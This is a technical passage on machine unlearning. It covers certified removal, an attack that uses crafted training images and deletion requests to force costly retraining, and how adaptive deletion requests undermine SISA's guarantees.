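Keeping data in reserve also lowers accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model reached 95.27% accuracy in the paper's earlier tests on the full data, compared with 91.51% when 30% of the data was in reserve, although other differences between the tests may explain part of the gap.

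These results all measure overall accuracy, and healing does not guarantee anything about an individual customer's prediction. In the five-point regression, replacing (10, 5) with a spare at (9, 5) would give a prediction of 4.95 at x = 8, much closer to the original 4.6 than the 8.0 predicted without a replacement. But high-leverage records are isolated, so they are the least likely to have a similar spare. An attacker with several records in a sparse region could also use up the spares there.

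Jasiorski and colleagues acknowledge that healing transfers some properties of the deleted record back to the model. They say its purpose is to meet formal requirements, "not a real removal of knowledge". A provider would need to decide whether that is acceptable for the person who asked to be forgotten.

### What certified removal guarantees

Certified removal resembles differential privacy but makes a different comparison. Let A be the training method, M the unlearning method, D the training data and z a record in D. In the definition that Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, in *Hard to Forget*, take from Guo and colleagues, unlearning must satisfy

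$$\Pr[M(D, z, A(D)) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D \setminus z) \in T] + \delta$$

for every set of models T, and the same inequality with the two probabilities swapped.

Differential privacy compares models trained with and without a record, whereas certified removal compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the record. Certified removal therefore limits only the error that the unlearning algorithm adds, not the effect of losing the data. It also covers only records in the training set, so it gives no guarantee for forged requests to delete other records.

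To meet the definition, Guo and colleagues' method adds a random term to the training objective, which hides small errors in later updates. After each update, the provider adds to a running upper limit on the accumulated error:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \gamma\, \lVert X \rVert_2\, \lVert \Delta\theta \rVert_2\, \lVert X \Delta\theta \rVert_2.$$

Here X contains the remaining inputs, Δθ is the change in the parameters, and γ bounds how fast the loss's curvature can change. When β exceeds the amount the noise can hide, the provider retrains from scratch and resets β to zero.

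### Forcing the provider to retrain

Marchant and colleagues use this rule to increase the amount of computation the provider must do. Their attacker contributes correctly labeled images, with small pixel changes chosen to make β grow as fast as possible, then requests their deletion one at a time. The table shows how many fast updates the provider could make to a logistic regression model before having to retrain it.

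| Dataset | Ordinary images | Attacker's images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 71.6 | 18.5 |
| MNIST, digits 3 and 8 only | 132 | 8.15 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 119 | 38.9 |
| HAR (movement sensors) | 42.2 | 8.95 |

The attacker's images hardly changed the models' accuracy, so an accuracy test would miss them. The attacker didn't need the provider's data. On the two-digit task, images designed with similar data forced retraining after 7.88 updates.

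Guo and colleagues found that retraining takes about a thousand times as long as a fast update. At that ratio, the attack on the two-digit task makes the average request take about 13 times as long. That is still about a ninth of the time needed to retrain for every request, so the attack removes most but not all of the speedup. With less noise and a weaker penalty, however, nearly every hostile request triggered retraining.

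More noise and a stronger penalty help, but they reduce accuracy. With the strongest settings tested on the two-digit task, the provider could make 512 fast updates under attack, but the model's accuracy before any deletions fell to about 92%, compared with 95% at a weaker penalty. Where deadlines allow, a provider could also process requests in batches so that it retrains at most once per batch.

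The attack doesn't work on linear regression because the curvature of its squared loss never changes, so γ is zero and β doesn't grow. Marchant and colleagues also note that exact updates for linear regression are immune because their running time doesn't depend on the values in the data.

### Requests that depend on earlier models

People may decide to delete their data because of what a published model reveals about them. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* shows that this can invalidate unlearning guarantees, including SISA's. The usual proof for SISA assumes that deletion requests are independent of the random split into shards, but published predictions can reveal information about that split.

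Suppose a provider splits the five records at random between two shards and publishes both models. A requester works out whether (4, 4) and (10, 5) are in the same shard, then asks to delete (1, 1) if they are and (2, 2) if they aren't. Whenever (1, 1) is deleted, then, (4, 4) and (10, 5) are in the same shard. Retraining with a new random split would put them together only half the time, so the unlearned model doesn't have the same distribution as a retrained one.

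Methods keep their guarantee if they use no randomness or draw all of it after the request. Levine and Feizi's design is deterministic, because its fixed hash and seeds always produce the same shards and models from the same data. The limit on a median or vote also holds for SISA, because that limit covers every possible set of deletions, however the attacker chooses them.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* also lists Guo and colleagues' certified removal among the safe methods. That is hard to reconcile with the version Marchant and colleagues attack, which draws its noise during training and keeps it until the next retraining.

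For methods such as SISA, the paper proves that a guarantee for independent requests also holds for dependent ones, with somewhat weaker parameters, if everything the provider publishes is differentially private with respect to the algorithm's internal randomness. A provider could meet this condition by adding noise when it combines the shard models' votes. In experiments on three image datasets, adding less noise than the proof requires was still enough to stop the deletion strategies that had exposed SISA's failure.

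*Forget Unlearning* (2022) proves that an algorithm can satisfy the stricter definition and still reveal deleted records, because later requests can carry information about them. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a requester who reads Alice's message on a bulletin board before deleting it. If the message mentions Bob, the requester deletes Bob's message next. Otherwise, the requester deletes Charlie's. Anyone who knows this rule can tell whether Alice's message mentioned Bob by seeing whose message is missing. *Forget Unlearning* therefore requires differential privacy for the records themselves, which brings back the drawback of added noise.
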